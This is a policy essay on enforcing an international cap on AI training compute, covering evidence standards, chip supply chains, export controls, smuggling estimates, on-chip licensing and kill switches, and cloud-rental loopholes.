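A response that is fast enough when an agreement begins may later become too slow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower. If the follower secretly continued its programme from the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader had stopped. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that began cheating after one year would need only 8.6 months, and one that began after two years only 5.7 months. A coalition that took six months to stop a violator would therefore be in time at first but too late after two years. The paper concludes that a longer agreement needs response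 standards that change over time, an earlier planned restart or additional safeguards. A cap on chip production, which the MIRI draft lets the Council impose, would slow the growth in computing power. The paper's figures depend on its assumptions about how fast compute and research advance.

### False alarms and slow findings

The coalition can err by punishing a state that has complied or by waiting for certainty while a violator finishes its work.

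Iraq is the best-known false alarm. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. UN inspectors returned that November and carried out more than 700 inspections without finding stocks of these weapons. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and the chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, asked for several more months. The United States and its allies invaded that month. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991 and had no active nuclear weapons programme.

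Some of the evidence against Iraq was much weaker than it looked. The claim about mobile biological laboratories came mainly from one defector, codenamed Curveball, whom American analysts had not interviewed and who later admitted lying. Reports that repeat one another are weaker evidence of a violation than independent checks that agree. A presidential commission found in 2005 that analysts had also reversed the burden of proof by requiring evidence that Iraq did not have weapons. Iraq could hardly supply that evidence because it had destroyed much of its stock in secret and kept poor records. Harack and colleagues describe the same difficulty for AI, where a government can open one system to inspectors but can't easily prove that no secret parallel system exists.

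In North Korea, inspectors had better evidence but could not follow it up. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples, and the plutonium's decay showed that there had been several operations. American satellite images also showed two suspected waste sites that North Korea had not declared. When the IAEA demanded access in February 1993, North Korea said the sites were military and refused. In March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

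The IAEA's board found North Korea in breach on 1 April, about ten months after inspections began. Under the safeguards agreement, the board only had to find that the agency could no longer verify that nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use, not that North Korea was building a bomb. The finding was sound, but it didn't get inspectors into the waste sites. The Security Council urged North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions.

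Both governments had failed to give inspectors a full account, but only North Korea was hiding a current programme. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that monitors could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, or make the refusal itself an offence. The second option is safer. A failure to admit inspectors within 24 hours is easy to prove and could bring a fixed penalty, such as a halt to chip deliveries, without anyone claiming to know what the site contained.

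In Syria, investigators had to establish both what had happened and who had done it. A sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people on 4 April 2017. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase three days later, relying on its own intelligence. In October, a joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, blamed the Syrian government. Russia then used its Security Council veto to end the team's mandate.

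OPCW members avoided the veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation assign blame itself. Its new team published its first findings in April 2020, about attacks three years earlier. The team did not blame the Syrian air force for the April 2018 chlorine attack on Douma until January 2023. The United States, Britain and France had bombed Syria within a week of that attack. The slower process did lead OPCW members to suspend Syria's voting rights in 2021, but it came too late to guide the military response. A compute coalition would need a quick provisional judgement to stop a training run, and could leave lasting penalties to a fuller inquiry.

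### How much proof each response needs

A simple rule helps to explain why different responses need different amounts of proof. Let p be the chance that the violation is real, F the harm done by acting if it isn't, and W the harm done by waiting if it is. Acting is the better choice when

p > F / (F + W)

If a mistaken pause would do 1 unit of harm and failing to pause a real violation would do 9, a pause makes sense when the probability of a violation is above 10%. If a mistaken air strike would do 90 units of harm and holding back from a real violation would do 10, the coalition should be at least 90% sure before striking. These numbers are invented, but it is reasonable to require more certainty for a strike than for a pause, because a coalition can end a pause and apologise, whereas a strike kills people and could start a war.

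The rule becomes dangerous if W is human extinction, because the required probability then falls almost to zero and a rumour could justify bombing. The American journalist Ron Suskind reported that Vice-President Dick Cheney reasoned similarly after the attacks of September 2001. Cheney held that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the government should respond as if it were certain. W should include only the extra harm from waiting for the next piece of evidence. For a run just above 10^24 FLOP, a few more days would add very little risk, but they could add a lot if the run was 1,000 times larger and earlier versions of the model had already behaved dangerously.

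The table sets out a reasonable standard for each response and who supports it or something close to it.

| Response | Standard of proof | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | A specific fact that needs explaining | The MIRI draft lets any party raise an ambiguous situation |
| Focused inquiry | An explanation that leaves the discrepancy open | *Verifying International Agreements on AI* |
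| Challenge inspection | Credible information | The MIRI draft; the Chemical Weapons Convention asks only that a request not be frivolous or abusive |
| Short pause of declared chips | Monitors can't confirm that the use is permitted | The MIRI draft |
| Partial penalty | A pattern of incidents that probably includes a breach | *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would allow penalties on ambiguous evidence, without setting a figure |
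| Finding of breach and full sanctions | Reasonable grounds to believe, with physical or documentary evidence | The OPCW's investigators use "reasonable grounds" |
| Force | Clear and convincing evidence | The American law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell |

The MIRI draft is least precise about force, the most serious response. It requires "credible information" before an inspection and "credible evidence" before force, but defines neither phrase. Many governments found the false pre-war claims about Iraq's weapons credible. The ICJ has applied a much stricter standard. In 2003 it considered whether Iran had laid the mine that damaged an American warship in 1988, found the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and rejected the American claim of self-defence.

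Supporters of the looser wording can reply that a secret AI project may never leave conclusive evidence, and that a coalition, unlike a court, has to act before the harm happens. This is a good argument for allowing inspections and pauses on weak evidence. It is less persuasive for using force, because a coalition that had used inspections and pauses early would usually know more by the time it had to consider an attack.

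Monitors can also doubt a state's compliance without having proof of guilt. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that monitors might accept 90% confidence that a state is complying. If their confidence fell to 80%, the state would fail that test but would still probably be innocent. That would justify more questions or an inspection, but not a finding of breach.

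## Cutting off new chips and disabling those already delivered

Once a coalition has found a state in breach, it can stop the state's supply of new chips without sending anyone across a border. Advanced AI chips depend on so few companies that cutting off supply is probably the coalition's strongest option short of force. But the chips the violator already owns would keep working. The coalition could disable them remotely only if the manufacturer had provided a way to do so, in most cases before delivery.

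### Who controls each step of production

A company such as Nvidia designs a chip and sends the design to a factory (a fab). The fab uses light to print the circuits onto silicon wafers, with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines for the finest circuits. Another plant then packages the processor, mounting it next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data. TSMC dominates both fabrication and packaging, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that no other company can match its scale or yield.

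| Step | Main companies | Governments with direct control | China's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States | Huawei and others |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | Older machines, and a prototype |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC, using an older process |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea for the first two, United States for Micron | CXMT, still building up production |

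Because a violator needs every one of these steps, a coalition only has to block one. If South Korea left the coalition and sold memory to violators, most of them would still have no processors to attach it to. China is the exception, because it can already make processors but is short of memory.

The United States also claims authority, under its foreign direct product rule, over goods made abroad with American designs, software or equipment. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, in December 2024 it extended this authority to foreign chipmaking tools that contain even one American chip, and told exporters to presume that all foreign chipmaking tools contain one. Washington can therefore put legal pressure on ASML, or on Japanese toolmakers such as Tokyo Electron, even when their own governments would rather let them sell.

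Besides refusing sales to outsiders, members would have to track new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that monitors follow each chip from the fab through testing and packaging to an approved data centre.

### What China can make for itself

SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, can't buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it prints advanced circuits with older machines that must expose the same layer several times, which raises costs and spoils more chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. Without foreign memory, the share could be around 1% by 2028. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that the software for Chinese chips is also unstable and poorly documented, and that Chinese developers therefore prefer Western chips when they can get them. Reuters reported in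 December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, but that it had not yet produced working chips.

Even a small share of Nvidia's output is a lot of computing power compared with the proposed thresholds. The Huawei data centre at Horinger has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, but with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents it could pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and 10^27 in about nine and a half months. A foreign cut-off could keep China well behind in a race but not under a cap. To enforce a cap, the coalition would need monitors inside Chinese fabs, which only Beijing can allow. Most other states have no domestic chips to use if foreign supplies are cut off.

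### Four years of American export controls

The closest real test of a cut-off is the American attempt to keep advanced chips from China, which began in October 2022. It has never been a complete ban. When the United States set performance limits, Nvidia designed weaker chips that complied. China imported almost $18 billion worth of one such chip, the H20, before the United States began to require a licence for it in April 2025. Together, these H20s had about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s. The United States lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports itself. The Trump administration later allowed some sales of the more powerful H200, but Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has since stopped selling it to China.

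The most ambitious version of the controls, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, never took effect. It would have limited chip sales to most of the world, partly to leave fewer spare chips that could reach China. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the rule's three tiers. Eighteen close allies and major chip producers would have had almost unrestricted access. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes would have had none. Every other country would have had a basic allocation of 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027, and approved companies could have imported more.

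The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, expected the middle tier to resent the caps and warned that countries such as India and the United Arab Emirates might develop their own chips and software together rather than stay dependent on Washington. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, so nobody can tell whether CSIS was right. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) dates the formal repeal to November 2026. The caps would not have kept anyone under MIRI's limit, because a country that put its whole basic allocation in one data centre could have passed 10^24 FLOP in about 11 hours.

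The replacement, in force since 19 November 2026, concentrates on the places where chips have gone missing. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for certain American-related companies. A similar rule covers exports to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Fabs and packaging plants anywhere need a licence to deliver certain advanced chips if the designer lacks American approval or authorisation, which makes it harder for a banned company to order through an intermediary. The rule also restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. If a government tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department could respond with import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access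 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's computing power.

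The researchers combined two estimates. One starts with chips that left legitimate sales channels. Indictments and news investigations covered almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that had allegedly disappeared or gone to China. The researchers lowered this figure to account for claims that might be false and shipments that might not have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000.

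Estimates of how many chips are smuggled depend heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Suppose investigators had confirmed 150,000 smuggled chips, a number invented for illustration. If they had detected 80% of the trade, the true total would be about 190,000. At 25% it would be 600,000, and at 10% it would be 1.5 million. These are the high, middle and low detection rates that Epoch AI considered. It based the middle rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

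The other estimate starts with the Chinese black market. The researchers multiplied the probable number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The result was about 700,000 chips.

The two figures are close, but they are not fully independent. Both rely on press reports, and some of the same chips may appear in both. The dealer model also draws on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank that put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips. CNAS researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS (2025) calls these data patchy and likely unreliable.

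Customs records provide separate evidence that smuggling was large, though they cover only one route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

The criminal cases range from a few hundred chips to tens of thousands. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two others over the diversion of about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The company is not a defendant. The indictment states explicitly that $510 million worth of the servers reached China. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that a Taiwanese broker in the same case pleaded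 guilty to four counts in November.

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian computer company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Prosecutors say his paperwork listed the destinations as Malaysia and Singapore, exports to which did not require a licence at the time (Los Angeles Times, *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026). NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* dates the alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024. Even if the prosecution succeeds, the buyers will have had the chips for at least two years.

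Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 advanced Nvidia servers had entered China. Even this much smaller case matters under a low limit. If each server held eight chips, each doing the work of about 2.3 H100s, the shipment could pass a limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 17 days. Smuggling would matter far less under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, since only the largest alleged schemes involved enough chips to reach it within a year.

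Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that the United States restricts, so American officials have had to stop the trade without help from Chinese authorities. If China belonged to the coalition, its customs service and police could search for smuggled chips too. The American record is therefore a reasonable guide to how well a cut-off aimed at China would work, but one that China helped to enforce would probably work better.

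### What Chinese developers trained anyway

Epoch AI's customs analysis found that 72% of the AI computing power that countries have acquired since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, counting the chips China made itself. The controls probably explain some of this gap, though American companies also had more money to spend. But Chinese developers have trained capable models with far fewer chips than the largest American companies use.

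DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model it developed into R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, modified H100s that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. A US House committee later concluded that DeepSeek had also used restricted Nvidia chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Whichever account is right, R1 was larger than the MIRI draft would allow.

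Huawei went further in 2025 with Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters (weights), which it said it had trained on 8,192 of its own Ascend chips. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so training Pangu Ultra on 13.2 trillion tokens would have taken about 10^25 FLOP. This doesn't prove that China could do the same with entirely domestic hardware, because the Canadian firm TechInsights found components from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix when it took apart samples of a later Ascend chip.

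Export controls have made large training runs more expensive in China and may have kept its developers from attempting the largest ones. They have not prevented runs of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, which need only a few thousand chips.

### Why the existing stock keeps working

An embargo stops the flow of new chips and leaves the violator's stock to wear out. If the violator starts with N0 chips and a fraction f of the remaining chips fails each year, the number still working after t years is

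N(t) = N0(1 − f)^t

With 100,000 chips and a failure rate of 9% a year, about 75,000 would still be working after three years. The table shows how this number changes with the failure rate.

| Yearly failure rate | Working after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 91,000 | 86,000 | 74,000 |
| 9% | 75,000 | 62,000 | 39,000 |
| 20% | 51,000 | 33,000 | 11,000 |

Published measurements of chip failure rates are scarce. The best-known come from Meta's 2024 account of training its Llama 3 model. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times and faults in their memory another 72 times. If each of these faults had destroyed a chip, the failure rate would have been about 9% a year. The true rate of permanent loss was probably lower, because technicians can clear some faults with a restart or a repair. But 54 days is too short to learn much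 about how chips behave in their fifth year, and a state under embargo would have trouble finding spare parts, though it could make its chips last longer by running them more gently or taking parts from broken machines.

Losing a quarter of the chips would barely affect a violator's ability to break a cap. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in about five and a half hours, and one of 75,000 would need about seven and a half. The embargo would do more to keep the violator from catching up with countries still buying chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter has recently grown 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, quarterly sales would be nearly 16 times larger after three years, while the violator's stock would have shrunk. But if the coalition had also stopped building, the violator would fall behind much more slowly.

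An embargo would also leave a violator with the chipmaking machines it already owns, but these need regular maintenance, parts and software from their manufacturers. Extending the embargo to servicing could therefore reduce the violator's chip production. The Match Act, a bill before the US Congress, would originally have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. Eastland reports that negotiators softened the ban to a requirement for American permission.

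### Licences that run out

A chip with offline licensing would do only as much work as its licence allowed. Its firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware, would count the work done. At the limit, the chip would stop or slow down until its owner obtained a new licence. To renew, the chip would produce a random number, which the owner would send to the licensing authority. The authority would issue a licence containing that number and a new allowance, signed with a private key. The chip would check the signature and reset its counter. Because each licence would contain a fresh number, the owner could not reuse an old one. The owner could load the new licence from a memory stick, so the chip would never have to connect to the internet.

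A coalition would enforce an embargo on such chips by not renewing their licences. The violator could still use the chips until the licences ran out, so the amount of computing each licence allowed would matter a great deal. An H100 running at 5 × 10^14 operations a second could perform about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP on a 30-day licence. A thousand chips could reach 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly above MIRI's limit of 10^24, and 100,000 chips could reach 1.3 × 10^26. To keep 100,000 chips below MIRI's limit, each licence would have to run out within five and a half hours. Licences could shut down a large cluster within weeks, but enforcing a low threshold on it would also require inspectors.

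Offline licensing is the option closest to use, and the only one that might cover some chips already in data centres. James Petrie, a researcher on chip security, published a design in 2024 that manufacturers could deliver as a firmware update. He estimated that existing chips might support it within a year if they could verify their firmware, block a return to earlier versions and store a few numbers securely. Based on public documents, the H100 appeared to be able to do all three. Many older chips can't. A government preparing to break the limits would not install the update, so the coalition would have to require it while members were still cooperating, perhaps as a condition of receiving new chips.

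American export law already provides a legal basis for such a system. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, the December 2024 rules treat a licence key as a new export of the software it unlocks. A company that needs permission to export the software therefore also needs permission to send a new key.

The signing key is the obvious weak point. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences, and if the authority lost it or went offline, lawful users' chips would stop working one after another. Requiring signatures from two governments would make theft less useful but give each government a veto over renewals. Petrie also warned that an owner with the right equipment could attack the chip physically, though doing this reliably to thousands of chips would be difficult.

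### Usage limits inside the chip

Besides counting operations, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees could restrict what an AI chip did and give outsiders reliable evidence of what it had done. In *Part III* of a series for ARIA, a British government research agency, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a second "guarantee processor" that would do this from beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Member states could agree on new rules and send them to the chips as updates. If someone tried to break into the enclosure, the device would disable itself.

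*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, suggests several limits of this kind, including a cap on FLOP and fixed groups of chips. A separate cap on each chip would achieve little, because a run of 10^24 FLOP on 10,000 chips requires only 10^20 from each. Fixed groups address this by letting each chip exchange data at full speed only with a small set of others, so thousands of chips can't easily train one model together. Developers could partly get around this by training over slower connections.

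Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their mechanisms, particularly those that alter hardware, are not ready for use. Aarne and Petrie think manufacturers could expand a basic version fairly quickly and, given enough time, make it very secure. Existing security modules would provide a start, but most are designed to resist commercial threats rather than governments trying to break into chips they own.

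States would also have to trust the design. A government might fear that the guarantee processor's designer had hidden a back door in it, a secret way to control or spy on the chip. Aarne and Petrie note long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rival countries could review an existing design together, develop a new one, or put two processors in each device, one from each side. The device would lock if the two disagreed. The second processor might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

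Production would need checks too. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one in every thousand finished devices. If a factory had secretly altered 1,000 devices, this would give a 63% chance of testing at least one of them. With only 100 altered devices, the chance drops to about 10%. Sampling could therefore deter a state from altering enough chips for a large training run, but it would do little to stop someone smuggling out the weights of a finished model, because one compromised device may be enough for that.

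Protective enclosures fitted to new chips at the factory would not protect chips already delivered without them. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could stockpile unprotected chips, legally or in secret, and train forbidden models on them. They propose that members register these chips and the data centres that hold them. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that devices outside the chip might monitor older hardware by measuring its power use and network traffic, but they consider it an open question whether this would work in every case.

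### Switching chips off from a distance

A remote shut-off, or kill switch, would let an authority stop a chip by sending it a command. The MIRI draft includes one, as do the proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre. Al Ramiah and colleagues also mention clusters that would shut down automatically when they exceeded a threshold.

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced lithography machines in Taiwan if China invaded. This is only a partial precedent for disabling chips, because TSMC owns those machines and wants to be able to disable them. An owner who was breaking the limits could block a shutdown command by disconnecting the data centre from the internet. A licence that expires is harder to evade because the chip stops working unless it receives a renewal.

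Nvidia has said that its chips contain no kill switches. A manufacturer might be able to add one to some recent models through a firmware update, but a hostile owner would refuse to install it. The dependable way to disable older chips is to cut power to the building, which requires someone on site.

A working kill switch would also attract criminals and foreign intelligence services. One stolen credential or faulty command could stop thousands of chips at once, including those running hospital or banking systems. Limiting each command to a single data centre and requiring approval from two authorities would reduce the damage but slow the response. A government might also use the switch for political ends.

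### Nvidia, Beijing and the bills in Congress

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's website that a kill switch or back door would create a weakness that hackers could exploit, and that governments should not require one. He cited the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s for encrypting telephone calls. It gave officials a way to listen in, and researchers soon found flaws in it. The comparison fits a kill switch better than it fits offline licensing, which would not have to give anyone access to the owner's data.

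Days earlier, on 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers called for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that there were any back doors. Beijing's worry has some basis, since a chip that an authority in Washington can control is a risk to any country that might quarrel with the United States. China also has a commercial reason to encourage doubt about Nvidia, because it wants its companies to buy domestic chips. If these features drove buyers to Huawei, the coalition would lose influence over those buyers. If China helped to lead the coalition, joint control of the licences might answer its objection.

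Nvidia also resisted tracking. Eastland reports that an industry group that includes the company said the technology was untested and might not be feasible. But researchers had already demonstrated a form of location check on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia changed course and announced that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show the location of their chips for government audits.

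The change came as Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42–0 in March 2026. That version did not require companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), although its supporters on the House China committee described it as requiring location checks. By December the bill was set to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

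Two other bills would tighten supply. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and others of similar power for at least 18 months. The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment and then impose controls on foreign companies directly. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had commented on the bills without endorsing them. In early December congressional leaders cleared all three for the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, but none was yet law.

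The Senate separately passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which still needed a House vote. It would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their reports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Their reports could uncover smuggled chips of any age, whereas the Chip Security Act's tracking requirement would mainly help with future exports. Neither bill would give the US government a way to switch a chip off.

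## Compute that falls between jurisdictions

A developer can spread a project over several countries so that each government sees only part of it. Under Article VIII of the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires someone in a second to remotely operate chips in a third.

### Three countries and one training run

Suppose the company has rented 10,000 H100s and will pass 10^24 FLOP in 2.3 days. Each of the three governments has some power over the project.

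The state where the chips are has the most direct power, because a government can enforce its law on its own territory. It can send inspectors, cut the electricity or order the data centre to end the contract, and any of these could stop the run within hours. But it may not know about the run, because if the customer encrypts its work, even the data centre's owner sees little more than a foreign customer paying for machines. A government that has sought investment from data centres may also prefer not to ask what their customers are doing.

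A state can regulate its own companies even when they act abroad, so the company's home state could order the directors to stop, freeze the company's bank accounts or prosecute. But the state's law might not cover computing done abroad, and if the directors defied the order, prosecutors would need evidence from the other two countries.

The engineer's state can arrest the engineer, but this would rarely stop the run, because the company could give the password to someone in a fourth country. The engineer is more useful as a witness who knows who ordered the run and where the chips are.

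Each government might assume that one of the others was dealing with the problem. Article VIII addresses this by making every party responsible for its own part. Parties may not fund, host or supervise banned research, or supply chips for it, so all three states would be in breach if they knowingly let the project continue. These prohibitions apply to research, such as work on much more efficient training methods, and the coalition would want equally explicit wording for the limits on training runs in Article IV.

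If only one of the three states belongs to the coalition, it matters a great deal whether that state has the chips, because the state with the chips can stop the run alone. If that state is outside the coalition, the other two can cut off the company's money and staff, but the chips may keep running until the job is finished.

### Renting chips abroad

Cloud rental is the largest of these gaps. In October 2023 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule left unclear whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had advised that supplying computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because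 the customer receives no goods, software or technology. Chinese companies could apparently still rent access to the restricted chips, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese customers from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). American investigators also suspect it of diverting chips to China. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the Trump administration has accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres.

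BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, narrows the gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will give more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users.

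The threshold equals the peak computing power of about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate reported by The Vanguard USA. If each chip sustained 5 × 10^14 operations a second, 750 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about a month, 10^25 in about ten months and 10^27 in about 85 years. A Chinese developer could therefore use rented chips to exceed MIRI's limit without triggering the new licence requirement. The rule adds together the chips in data centres that share work as a single system, but a customer might escape it by renting 700 chips from each of three unrelated companies and connecting them itself.

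The rule also applies to chips after delivery. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, the change of use counts as a new transfer and needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.

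BIS may not have the authority to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend its powers to cloud computing. The House has passed the bill, but the Senate has not. BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rentals, but Morrison Foerster considers that claim open to challenge.

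The MIRI draft would let non-members rent chips in member states, because monitors would check how the chips were used, whoever the customer was. Scher and colleagues add that members could ban such rentals if necessary. But the coalition's inspectors can still check rented chips, and a customer that can't rent has more reason to build its own data centre.

### What a cloud provider can check

Governments increasingly expect cloud providers to establish who their customers are. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS requires some export licence applicants to list remote users who are located in, or have owners in, China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Under the November rule, BIS expects exporters to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make. According to WilmerHale, if a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation.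 National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the rule also covers access through intermediaries, so a Chinese company can't avoid it just by renting from a reseller.

Nvidia also refuses to sell to companies that rent more than half their chips to Chinese firms. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent out 49,000 of them to Chinese firms without exceeding Nvidia's limit, though it would now need an American licence. Those 49,000 chips could pass 10^24 FLOP in about 11 hours. The proposed Cloud Security Act would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A voluntary scheme would probably miss many cases, because a provider that reports a customer may lose that customer's business.

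A customer's identity matters less under a cap that applies to everyone. Monitors would mainly need to know how much computing the customer had used, which a provider can estimate from its bills without reading private data. At 5 × 10^14 operations a second, one H100 performs 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 560,000 chip-hours and would cost about $1.1 million at $2 an hour. Providers could report every customer whose bill passed, say, a tenth of that amount, and monitors could add up the reports from different providers.

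Many of the reports would concern innocent customers. A company that ran 1,000 H100s for a month to answer its users' questions would use about 720,000 chip-hours without training anything. Monitors should therefore respond to a large bill by asking what the computing was for, and they would need other evidence to conclude that the customer had breached the limits.

### Subsidiaries and shell owners

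In May 2026, BIS confirmed that American chip controls require exporters to get a licence before supplying a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this applies wherever the subsidiary is, so a Chinese company can't escape the control by opening an office in Singapore.

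Ownership rules need a cut-off, and companies can keep their stakes just below it. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm in which they own 50% or more. A blacklisted company could own 49% of a firm and still control it through contracts or a friendly shareholder. In November 2025 BIS suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, exporters are asked to look for indirect control as well as ownership.

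A worldwide cap would make a company's nationality less important, because the same limit would apply to everyone. But a company could still hide the size of a project by splitting it among shell companies that appear to be separate customers. The agreement could require providers to treat customers under common control as one. Providers would then need reliable ownership records, which only the states where the shell companies are registered can supply.

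### How far American law reaches

American export law covers goods in the United States and American goods anywhere in the world. The foreign direct product rule extends the law to the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan, so the United States claims jurisdiction when a Malaysian company sends one of these chips to a neighbouring country. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule keeps this worldwide reach for advanced chips.

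The United States can enforce the rule without sending police abroad. BIS can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which cuts the company off from controlled American goods. Like any embargo, this does little about the chips the company already has.

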